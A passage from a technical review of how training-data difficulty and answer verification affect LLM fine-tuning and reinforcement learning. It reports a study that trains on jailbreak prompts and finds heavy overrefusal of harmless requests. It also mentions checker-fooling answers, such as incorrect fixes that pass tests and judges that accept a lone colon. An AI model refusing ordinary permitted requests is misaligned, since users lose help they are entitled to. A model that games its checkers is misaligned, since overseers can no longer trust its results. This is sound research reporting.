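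The pattern also held for a Llama model, for science questions, and when Liu and colleagues measured difficulty in other ways. When they grouped examples by the base model's loss, the best range moved from 0.6–0.8 with little data to 1.2–1.4 with more. When they grouped them by fail rate, the best range moved from 0–25% to 25–50%. Questions with a fail rate above 50% were therefore not the best choice even in the larger training sets. However, those fail rates came from a much larger model, so the questions were probably harder for the models being trained.

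Dataset size does not explain the results in the table of thirds, however. Each third of the OpenMath subset has about 67,000 examples, compared with about 31,000 for OpenR1-Math, yet OpenMath's easy third worked best. If more data always favoured harder examples, OpenMath's best third would have been harder than OpenR1-Math's. The thirds are relative to each dataset, so "easy" may mean different things in the two, but a developer choosing by size alone would still have picked the wrong third.

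### Two gaps in an arithmetic experiment

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause using iGSM, a program that generates arithmetic word problems with a chosen number of operations. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with two to eight operations to teach it the format. They then fine-tuned copies of this model, each on problems with a single fixed number of operations, and tested every copy on problems with two to twenty operations.

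The overall pattern matched the grid, and the scores at each test level showed two kinds of failure. Training on easy problems improved the model on easy tests but made it worse on hard ones. Training on too few very hard problems made it worse at every level, including the one it had trained on. The training loss had already levelled off in these runs, so training longer was unlikely to help. The model had fitted its examples without learning to solve new problems like them. With more examples, training on hard problems began to improve results on hard tests, while training on easy problems still brought little improvement.

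Liu and colleagues describe these failures as two gaps. The generalisation gap is the drop in performance from the training examples to new problems of the same kind. The extrapolation gap is the further change in performance from those new problems to the test problems. More training data narrows only the generalisation gap. Harder training data widens that gap but narrows the extrapolation gap if the test is hard.

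A simple formula shows why the best difficulty would then rise with the amount of data. Suppose the generalisation gap is $a\,d/\sqrt{n}$ and the extrapolation gap is $b/d$, where $d$ is difficulty, $n$ is the number of examples and $a$ and $b$ are constants. These forms are invented for illustration. Their sum is smallest at

$$d=\sqrt{b/a}\;n^{1/4}$$

so sixteen times as much data doubles the best difficulty.

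The arithmetic problems also helped explain mixed results with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Dynamic Fine-Tuning was less sensitive to difficulty than ordinary SFT and performed better when the problems were too hard for the amount of data. With enough data, ordinary SFT performed better.

### What the PAC-Bayes argument proves

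Liu and colleagues support this account with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. It treats the parameters before and after fine-tuning as random, with distributions $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ and $\pi_{\text{train}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{train}}+C\,(G+V),\qquad G=\sqrt{\frac{K+2.5\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)+8}{2n-1}}$$

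Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected test loss, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss and $C$ is the largest possible loss. $K$ is the KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{train}}$ from $\pi_{\text{pre}}$, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution of parameters. $V$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and training distributions give to any set of examples. $V$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

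The term $G$ is the generalisation gap, which shrinks as $n$ grows. With a KL divergence of 1,000 and $\delta=0.05$, $G$ falls from 0.72 at 1,000 examples to 0.06 at 128,000. The term $V$ is the extrapolation gap, which does not depend on $n$. Liu and colleagues argue that harder data raises the KL divergence because it requires a larger change to the model, but lowers the total variation because it resembles hard test questions more closely.

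The inequality follows from standard results, but it doesn't prove either part of that argument. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not imply a higher KL divergence for harder data, and they call their use of it interpretive.

The claim about total variation fails in the paper's own arithmetic experiment. The test problems are spread evenly over 19 levels and each training set uses only one, so the total variation between them is $1-1/19$, or about 0.95, for every training level in the tested range. Total variation measures overlap, not how close two levels are, so problems with 14 operations count as no more similar to problems with 15 than problems with two do. A value of 0.95 also makes the bound almost useless, because the loss cannot exceed $C$ anyway.

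The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes from the experiments, most of which measure difficulty by chain length. An example in the longest range has at least sixteen times as many tokens as one in the shortest, so a set of the longest examples contains far more text than a set of the same number of the shortest. This may explain some of the advantage of hard data in large sets. A small model trained on a few very long solutions may also learn to write at length without reaching an answer, and would then score badly for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the mathematics. The arithmetic experiment controls difficulty better, but its problems also get longer as operations are added.

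Kordi and colleagues found that length correlates with difficulty even more weakly outside mathematics. The low score for the hard third of OpenScience may therefore have little to do with how hard the questions are.

### How well the trade-off explains the conflict

Kordi and colleagues' results fit the trade-off well, since they trained on at most about 1,200 different questions. Lu and colleagues also used little data when they compared easy, medium and hard examples, training for 100 steps with 16 examples per step. But when they later repeated the image-classification experiment with 100,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored higher on ImageNet-R after training on only the medium examples (66.9%) than after training on the full set (63.2%).

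The projects *s1* and *LIMO* pose the opposite problem, because about a thousand hard questions were enough for large gains. Their models had 32 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues find that stronger models can use harder data. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because almost any result that the amount of data doesn't explain can be attributed to the model's strength.

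The training answers probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the translation experiment, the prompt contained the prescribed term, so the model only had to learn to use it. An image label gives the right answer but doesn't show how to reach it. If the model can't work out the label, it can lower its loss by memorising details of that image, which won't help with a drawing of the same object.

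### Hard questions in reinforcement learning

Training on hard questions has worked well in reinforcement learning. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models with GRPO on a tenth of the available questions, chosen by the base model's pass rate. The table gives the gain on GSM8K in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
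|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth also gave the largest gains on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects. But the gains on GSM8K are suspiciously large. To improve by 39.4 points, Qwen3-14B must have started at 60.6% or lower, which is poor for such a model on grade-school problems. Some of the improvement may come from learning to format answers in a way the checker accepts. The paper's evidence on harder problems is limited. On 15 AIME questions with eight attempts each, Qwen3-4B solved five before any training and six after training on the hardest tenth.

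GRPO benefits from hard questions because of how it scores answers. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. For a question with pass rate $p$, the chance of a mixed group of eight is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$:

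| Pass rate | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group | 0% | 8% | 57% | 99% | 57% | 8% | 0% |

Questions with pass rates of 10% and 90% are equally likely to give a mixed group. But as the model improves, the hard question moves towards 50%, where nearly every group is mixed, while the easy one moves towards 100% and stops contributing to training. Pikus and colleagues found mixed groups in 30% to 40% of training steps on the hardest tenth of GSM8K, compared with 4% to 8% on the easiest.

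Results from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. Even on the easiest tenth of examples, it produced mixed groups in 21% of steps, and it gained 36.5 points, close to the 40.3 it gained from the hardest tenth.

This advantage does not carry over to SFT on supplied answers. In GRPO, a question that the model never solves produces no reward signal, so an impossible or faulty question mostly wastes computation. SFT trains on the supplied answer whether or not the model could have produced it, and an answer that is unlikely under the model produces a large gradient. Rejection sampling on the model's own answers is closer to GRPO because it drops questions for which the model produced no correct answer, but using a teacher's answers can put those questions back in the training set.

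Lu and colleagues argue that this built-in filter is a large part of why reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT. When they imitated the filter by training only on medium examples, SFT averaged 60.4% on the out-of-distribution tests with the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly above GRPO. Keeping the easy examples as well gave 61.1%, so most of the benefit came from removing the hard ones. This is compatible with the findings of Pikus and colleagues. Their hardest tenth kept producing mixed groups, so it must have included many questions that the model could sometimes solve.

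### SFT scores as predictors of later reinforcement learning

Many developers use SFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and the data that gives the best score after SFT may not give the best final model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO. In one set of experiments on Llama-3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO.

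Short examples were one cause. They resemble what the model already writes, so training on them raised the SFT score faster than training on randomly chosen examples. However, the final score after reinforcement learning was significantly lower. This supports Meta's reason for removing easy SFT data from Llama 4, although Kang and colleagues selected examples by length rather than by a direct measure of difficulty.

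Too much repetition during SFT can raise a model's score at first but lower it after reinforcement learning. In one comparison on MATH-500, Llama-3-8B scored 5 points higher after SFT on repeated data than after SFT on varied, unrepeated data, but almost 6 points lower after reinforcement learning. A little repetition still helped. In most experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

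Pass@k at a large $k$ predicts the final result better than pass@1 does, because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the others, while a second solves every question 30% of the time. The first model has the higher pass@1, 50% against 30%, but its pass@64 is also 50%, while the second model's is almost 100%. GRPO therefore has far more room to improve the second model.

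When Kang and colleagues compared different SFT datasets, the rank correlation between the SFT score and the final score was 0.69 for Llama and 0.70 for Mistral. With pass@64 as the predictor, it rose to 0.94 and 0.98. Loss on held-out examples predicted the final score about as well when they varied the number of examples and epochs within one dataset. This loss is less useful for choosing between datasets if each has its own held-out examples, because some texts are harder to predict than others.

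Every SFT dataset substantially raised Qwen3-4B's score, but with most of them, the final score after reinforcement learning was no better, or even worse, than with reinforcement learning alone. Only the longest examples and a mixture of the longest and shortest improved the final score.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, studied the same sequence with up to 889,000 SFT examples. They fitted curves to estimate the highest score a model could reach after both stages. The amount of SFT data had the largest effect on this maximum, and harder data raised it further. They recommend starting reinforcement learning once the held-out loss has levelled off or just begun to rise.

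Ding and colleagues also found that the lowest held-out loss during SFT predicted the ceiling. They measured this loss on the same 199 examples for every dataset, which makes the losses comparable but may favour training data that resembles those examples.

### Safety training on the hardest prompts

Safety training shows how emphasis on hard examples can change a model's behaviour on prompts outside the training set. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a harmful answer from a model, for instance by presenting the request as role play. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, selected the jailbreaks that worked best on the model they were about to train, then taught it to respond as it did when they failed:

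1. Sample 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts.
2. Have three judge models label each answer, and count it as harmful if at least two agree.
3. Keep the prompts with both harmful and harmless answers, which left 2,388 for Llama-3-8B and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B.
4. Rank these prompts by their share of harmful answers.
5. Fine-tune the model on the hardest half, with one of its own harmless answers to each prompt as the training response.

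"Hardest" is relative here, since a prompt could be in the top half if it produced a harmful answer about 10% of the time. Most of the remaining prompts produced one in at most three of the 64 attempts, so they offered little to learn from.

Gupta and colleagues compared this with training on a random half of the same prompts and on ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak test set that succeeded and the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused. "Look-alikes" are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

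| Training prompts | 8B: attack success | Look-alikes refused | Ordinary prompts refused | 3B: attack success | Look-alikes refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
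| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Training on either the hardest half of the examples or a random half cut attack success rates from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%. But refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94% across two sets of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, and the models also refused a third to a half of ordinary harmless prompts. Although each training answer was acceptable for its prompt, the training set contained only jailbreak prompts, so a model could fit it by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak, without learning to recognise harmful requests.

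The random half did almost the same damage, so the emphasis on hard prompts was not the main cause. For the 3-billion-parameter model, part of the apparent safety gain also came from fine-tuning in general. Training on ordinary harmless prompts alone lowered the success rate of attacks against it from 20.1% to 11.8%.

Alternating the jailbreaks with an equal number of look-alikes, paired with answers in which the model had helped, partly fixed the problem. Refusals of look-alikes fell to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, still well above where they started, and attack success went back up by 2 to 6 points. On WildGuardMix, another jailbreak test, the larger model lost most of its safety gain. Attacks on it succeeded 3.2% of the time before training, 0.3% after training on the hardest half alone, and 2.9% when look-alikes were mixed in. Mixing look-alikes with the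 random half raised the rate to 4.4%, which is worse than no training.

Choosing the hardest prompts made a clearer difference in these mixtures. Compared with random prompts, they lowered attack success on WildJailbreak by about 3 points but raised refusals of look-alikes by 11 to 19 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier jailbreaks, teaches the model to make finer distinctions. They tested only equal numbers of jailbreaks and look-alikes, so a developer might reach a similar balance with random jailbreaks and fewer look-alikes, without ranking the prompts.

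## Checking generated answers before training on them, and what happens without a check

Difficulty weighting multiplies the influence of every answer the verifier accepts, including the wrong ones. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a false positive, and a right answer that it rejects is a false negative. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts.

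### Answer keys

A checker with an answer key extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the stored one. Acceptance means only that the two match under the checker's rules, and simple rules may reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors. On maths, rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 99% but an average recall of 86% to 93%. On general science questions, recall was between 35% and 58%.

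In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the answer extractor, the verifier version and the filtering rule with any claim of correctness.

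### Right answers, wrong reasoning

Checking a solution against an answer key tests only the final answer, but SFT trains on every token of the reasoning. A solution can reach the right number through a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators found wrong steps in 3.5% of solutions with correct answers on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

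In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within a single sampling run. They had Qwen3-8B answer each question up to eight times and marked its answers against an answer key. They then grouped the questions by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, leaving out questions it solved in both of its first two attempts. Three mathematicians with doctorates read 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from, and two model judges read 1,000 from each. The table gives the percentage that the mathematicians and the model judges marked as incorrect.

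| Attempts needed | Mathematicians | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| 3–4 | 35.0 | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| 5–8 | 49.0 | 24.4 | 12.6 |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors. Only one mathematician read each solution, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The model judges found roughly half as many flaws as the mathematicians did, or fewer, so a developer who audits a training set with a model judge may badly underestimate how many flaws it contains.

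Sampling more answers to a problem makes it more likely that at least one will be correct by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would get the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a manual audit of AIME answers from pools of up to 1,024 samples, which found three that reached the right number through an invalid derivation.

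Estimates of how often correct answers contain flawed reasoning depend on what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses its own score for reasoning quality and finds flaws in 50% to 69% of the correct answers of three small models. On GSM8K, the range was 44% to 63%, while the annotators of *ProcessBench* found flaws in 3.5%. The difference in models may explain part of this gap, but the score probably also counts many harmless lapses.

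It is less clear how much flawed reasoning harms training. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), about 34% of solutions with correct answers failed at least one of several reasoning checks. After one round of training on GSM8K, the model scored 47.2% on MATH-500 with those checks, 46.4% with a check of final answers alone and 46.8% with no check. The scores differ by four questions or fewer, and the reasoning checks led to clearly higher scores only in later rounds.

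*Hint Tuning* (2026) argues for keeping some wrong answers. Removing the solutions with wrong answers cut its training set from 1,000 to 421 and eliminated most of the long attempts at difficult problems. Models trained on the full set adjusted the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question, while models trained on the filtered set largely did not. The full set was also more than twice as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong answers.

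Checking a solution against an answer key also doesn't measure its tone, its habits or whether it expresses doubt, and training can change all of these.

### Running the code

A program that passes a set of tests may still fail on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that 15.3% of a base model's programs for MBPP passed the original tests but failed a longer set, although on inspection only about half of these were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

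Tests can also be too strict, as the audit of SWE-Gym by Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed. Tests written by language models seem especially prone to this. In one study, 61.9% of model-written replacement tests were defective and rejected the reference fix.

Formal proof checkers leave less unchecked. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step, can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

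### Reward models and judges

A reward model learns to score answers from examples of better and worse ones, so a high score means an answer resembles the ones marked as better in its training data. Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), training such a model only on its final choice left its accuracy about the same, but it stopped checking the answers carefully and relied on simpler cues such as style.

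Process reward models score each step of a solution and could in principle catch solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, but early ones did this poorly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that every open model it tested, apart from the two it introduced, caught fewer than half of such solutions.

A model judge decides whether to accept an answer, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer, but its acceptance doesn't prove that the answer is right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that rule-based checkers and judges tend to make opposite kinds of errors, and one comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey illustrates this. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some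 judges accept a response consisting of a single colon. Adding more judges helps less than expected because they make similar mistakes. Nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

In reinforcement learning, the harm from a checker's errors depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger them. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions at random, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the noise. In a controlled arithmetic task, however, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A single round of rejection sampling gives a model less chance to learn to exploit such an error, because the model generating the answers isn't updated during the round. But if some accepted answers already exploit it, SFT will teach the model to produce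 more of them.

### How hard questions amplify a filter's mistakes

Let $p$ be the true pass rate of a question, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and $r$ its recall. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f+p\,r}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers to a question with a pass rate of 80%, it accepts 8,000 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 0.25% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the pass rate is 2%, it accepts 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, and the share that is wrong rises to 33%.

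The table also shows the formula's results for the judge from the MATH-500 comparison and for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Recall | Error share at pass rate 80% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical checker | 1% | 100% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 33% |
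| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 60.8% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% | 62% |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 83.8% | 9.1% | 29% | 62% | 95% |

These figures assume that a verifier's error rates stay the same on harder questions, which is often optimistic. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter.

Emphasis on hard questions moves the training set towards the right-hand side of this table. Take the three questions used earlier to illustrate DART-Math, with pass rates of 90%, 30% and 2%, and apply the hypothetical checker. If no cap stops the sampling, the three selection rules give these results:

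| Selection rule | Accepted answers | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all accepted answers from 40 samples per question | 50 | 1.4% |
| Uniform: 40 accepted answers per question | 120 | 12% |
| Prop2Diff: quota of 192 × fail rate | 338 | 19% |

The error share rises more than thirteenfold even though the checker is the same in each case. If the model can never solve a question, a checker with a 1% false-positive rate will still fill a quota of 40 after about 4,000 samples, and every accepted answer will be wrong. Tong and colleagues checked answers against an answer key, which rarely lets a wrong final answer through, so their datasets probably contain far fewer of these errors. Flawed reasoning behind correct answers is a bigger concern for such datasets.

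Rao and colleagues derive the same formula and prove that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if it took more attempts to find. Their measurements suggest that the effect is milder than a constant false-positive rate would predict. In the two-attempt group, the key accepted half the answers and 28% of these were incorrect, which implies that it accepted about 22% of incorrect solutions. At that rate, almost every accepted solution in the hardest group would be incorrect, but the mathematicians found that only 49% were. A flawed solution to a hard question is probably less likely to reach the right number.

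Sampling more answers per question also brought no benefit in their training runs. They used an answer key to build pairs of accepted and rejected answers, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the accepted ones. Sampling 16 answers per question instead of two tripled the number of pairs, but the average score on five maths tests was 20.7%, compared with 21.7% for two. False positives may explain this, but another possible reason is that learning answers the model rarely produces requires larger changes to its parameters.

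### The return on a precise filter

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much a filter's mistakes harm supervised training. In one experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote complete computer games for the Godot game engine from short descriptions. A lenient check only opened each project and quit. A strict check also required the project to load without errors. The lenient check accepted 887 of the 888 projects, while the strict check accepted only 73.

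The model was retrained on the original training set plus 67 accepted projects. With the strict check, the share of new projects for unfamiliar types of game that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%. With the lenient check, it was 8.6%, no better than before.

A game can launch cleanly without being any good. Zhou and colleagues wrote a trivial project with two moving objects that launched cleanly, but a judge found that it met none of the 25 test descriptions. The same judge found that the generated games did improve along with the launches, with the number that both launched and followed their description rising from 5.0 to 7.4 per 100 after the strict round. Zhou and colleagues chose an execution check over a visual judge because the visual judge was easy to fool. Replacing plain rectangles with real artwork raised its art score by 80% with the code unchanged, and randomly chosen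 artwork raised the score as much as relevant artwork did.

A second experiment used introductory programming problems from APPS, a public dataset with test suites. After light SFT, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 test problems. Zhou and colleagues then retrained it on sets of 1,300 of its own programs:

| Programs in the training set | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 20.4 | 41.5 |
| Pass every test | 25.5 | 44.8 |
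| Pass at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5 | 41.0 |
| Valid syntax, but fail at least one test | 20.3 | 38.3 |

Training on programs that passed only some of the tests still helped a little. The gap between this and the strict filter is larger than most developers would see, because a real partial check would also accept programs that pass every test. When Zhou and colleagues included those programs, the strict filter's lead fell from 3.0 points to 1.0.

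One experiment measured the effect of precision directly by replacing some correct programs with incorrect ones for the same problems, while keeping the size of the set fixed. The results are averages over 23 training runs.

| Share of programs that are correct | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in pass@1, points | 7.4 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Gain if proportional to precision | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

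The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision. If the same held elsewhere, a training set with 33% wrong answers would give about two-thirds of the benefit of a clean one. But the relationship was measured on only one model and one type of task, and the incorrect programs were ordinary failures rather than answers that exploit a weakness in the checker.

Rejecting correct answers does much less harm than accepting incorrect ones. Hiding three-quarters of the correct programs for every problem lowered pass@1 by only 0.03 points, while making a quarter of the training programs incorrect lowered it by 1.58. But each problem supplied the same number of training programs in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a filter rejects the only correct answer to a hard question.

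False negatives matter more in reinforcement learning, because they teach the model to avoid right answers instead of merely leaving them out. Zhou and colleagues added each kind of error separately to GRPO at a rate of 25%. Judged by an accurate check, 69.6% of the model's training answers were correct with a clean verifier, 62.9% with false positives and 60.8% with false negatives. The final test scores were too noisy to show which error was worse.

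They also compared better filtering with more sampling, training on 900 programs in every case. Raising the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points with the strict filter and 0.31 with the partial filter, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. On the same task, the strict filter with 8 samples beat the partial filter with 32 by 1.78 points while using a quarter of the computation for sampling and testing. As in the first APPS comparison, the partial set contained no fully correct programs, so a more realistic partial filter would probably have come closer to the strict one.

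A strict filter rejects more answers, so it needs more samples to fill a training set of the same size. In the Godot experiment, the strict check would need about twelve times as many samples as the lenient one. The number of extra samples needed falls as the model improves.

### Models that check their own answers

When no answer key or test exists, the model can check its own answers, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that produced an error. One simple self-check treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions, so this check is least reliable on the hard questions that difficulty weighting emphasizes most.

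Lee and Liang designed Self-Verified Distillation to be stricter. The model writes eight solutions to each question and puts every solution through three stages:

1. Infer the question from the solution alone, then check that it matches the original question.
2. Look for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. Decide whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model repeats each stage five times, and a solution must pass every time. The first stage takes two calls to the model, so checking one solution takes up to 20 calls. The trained model learns from the first accepted solution to each question.

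Requiring every judgement to accept an answer lowers both the false-positive rate and recall. If each judgement accepted 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and the judgements were independent, all five would accept only 0.2% of the wrong answers and 59% of the right ones. Repeated judgements by one model are far from independent, so the real reduction in false positives is likely to be much smaller.

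Lee and Liang took 53,125 maths, 26,041 science and 9,168 programming questions from a public dataset and discarded the supplied answers. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over two tests in each subject.

| Model | Maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives larger gains for the 4-billion-parameter model (16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points) because each figure is the sum of the gains on the two tests.

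Some of the improvement didn't depend on checking. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on unfiltered answers raised its scores by an average of 2.4 points in maths and 3.3 in science, but lowered them by 1.6 in programming. The benefit of the filter in maths is uncertain. Compared with training on unfiltered answers, filtering added 6.0 points on the two final tests but only about 1.2 on the four tests used to choose the best version of the model.

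A simpler filter, which checked five times whether the solution was correct, gave an average gain of 4.9 points in maths, compared with 8.4 for the three-stage filter. The three-stage filter used up to four times as many checking calls, so its design may not account for the whole difference. Training on every accepted solution instead of one per question also gave a gain of 4.9 points. Keeping them all probably gives easy questions more weight, as in ordinary rejection sampling.

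Lee and Liang also tried the checks at test time instead of in training. This took up to 168 calls per problem, yet the trained models, using a single call, did better in five of six comparisons. Lee and Liang acknowledge that the model may accept wrong solutions and that training on these could reinforce its mistakes.

### Training on unchecked answers

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained a model on its own solutions to about 10,000 competitive-programming problems without running the programs to check them. They sampled one solution per problem, discarded only empty answers and single-line stubs, and trained on the rest with ordinary SFT.

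However, the sampling settings were unusual. The temperature for Qwen3-30B-Instruct was 1.6, well above the recommended 0.7. Two common rules also limited the choice of tokens at every step. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, here 20. Top-p sampling then keeps the most probable of these until their combined probability reaches a threshold, here 0.8.

They tested six models on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems. For the four Qwen models, the last column compares the trained model with the original model at its best temperature.

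| Model | Pass@1 before | After | Lead over best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | – |

For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the gain was largest on hard problems, where pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. Its pass@1 also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on an older set of 374 problems, so the improvement wasn't limited to the smaller test. The original model's score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures tested.

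The evidence is weaker for the Thinking models, which write long reasoning before they answer. The larger one gained 2.1 points, or fewer than three problems, and only 0.8 points on the older set. These models also trained for 300 steps instead of 2,500, or about one pass through the data instead of eight.

### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two situations in a program. At a "lock", the context leaves only one sensible next token, although many wrong ones still have a little probability. At a "fork", several tokens would work and may lead to different algorithms. A single temperature has to compromise between the two, because raising it adds variety at forks but also makes wrong tokens more likely at locks.

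Training on truncated samples can affect locks and forks differently. Suppose that at a lock the right token has a probability of 99% and ten wrong tokens have 0.1% each. A temperature of 1.6 lowers the right token's probability to 88%, which still exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.8, so only the right token can appear there in the training data. At a fork, suppose three good tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 29%, and the same ten wrong tokens share the rest. After the temperature change and truncation, only the three good tokens remain, at 38%, 31% and 31%. SFT then raises the probability of the right token at the lock while keeping all three good tokens likely at the fork.

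Dynamic Fine-Tuning would eventually leave only the most common token at a fork, but Zhang and colleagues' method can keep several. After training, their model put more of its probability on the highest-ranked tokens, yet raising the temperature produced more variety among those tokens than it had before. A simulation with one fork and three locks on each successful path showed the same pattern. The best achievable success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the temperature that achieved it rose from 0.64 to 2.09.

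The training answers weren't checked as whole answers, but truncation did filter their tokens using the model's own probabilities. It removes an unlikely token whether that token is a typing error or the start of an unusual but correct solution, and it can't detect a mistake to which the model assigns high probability. In shorter training runs, the best result with truncated samples was 49.7%, higher than any result without truncation.

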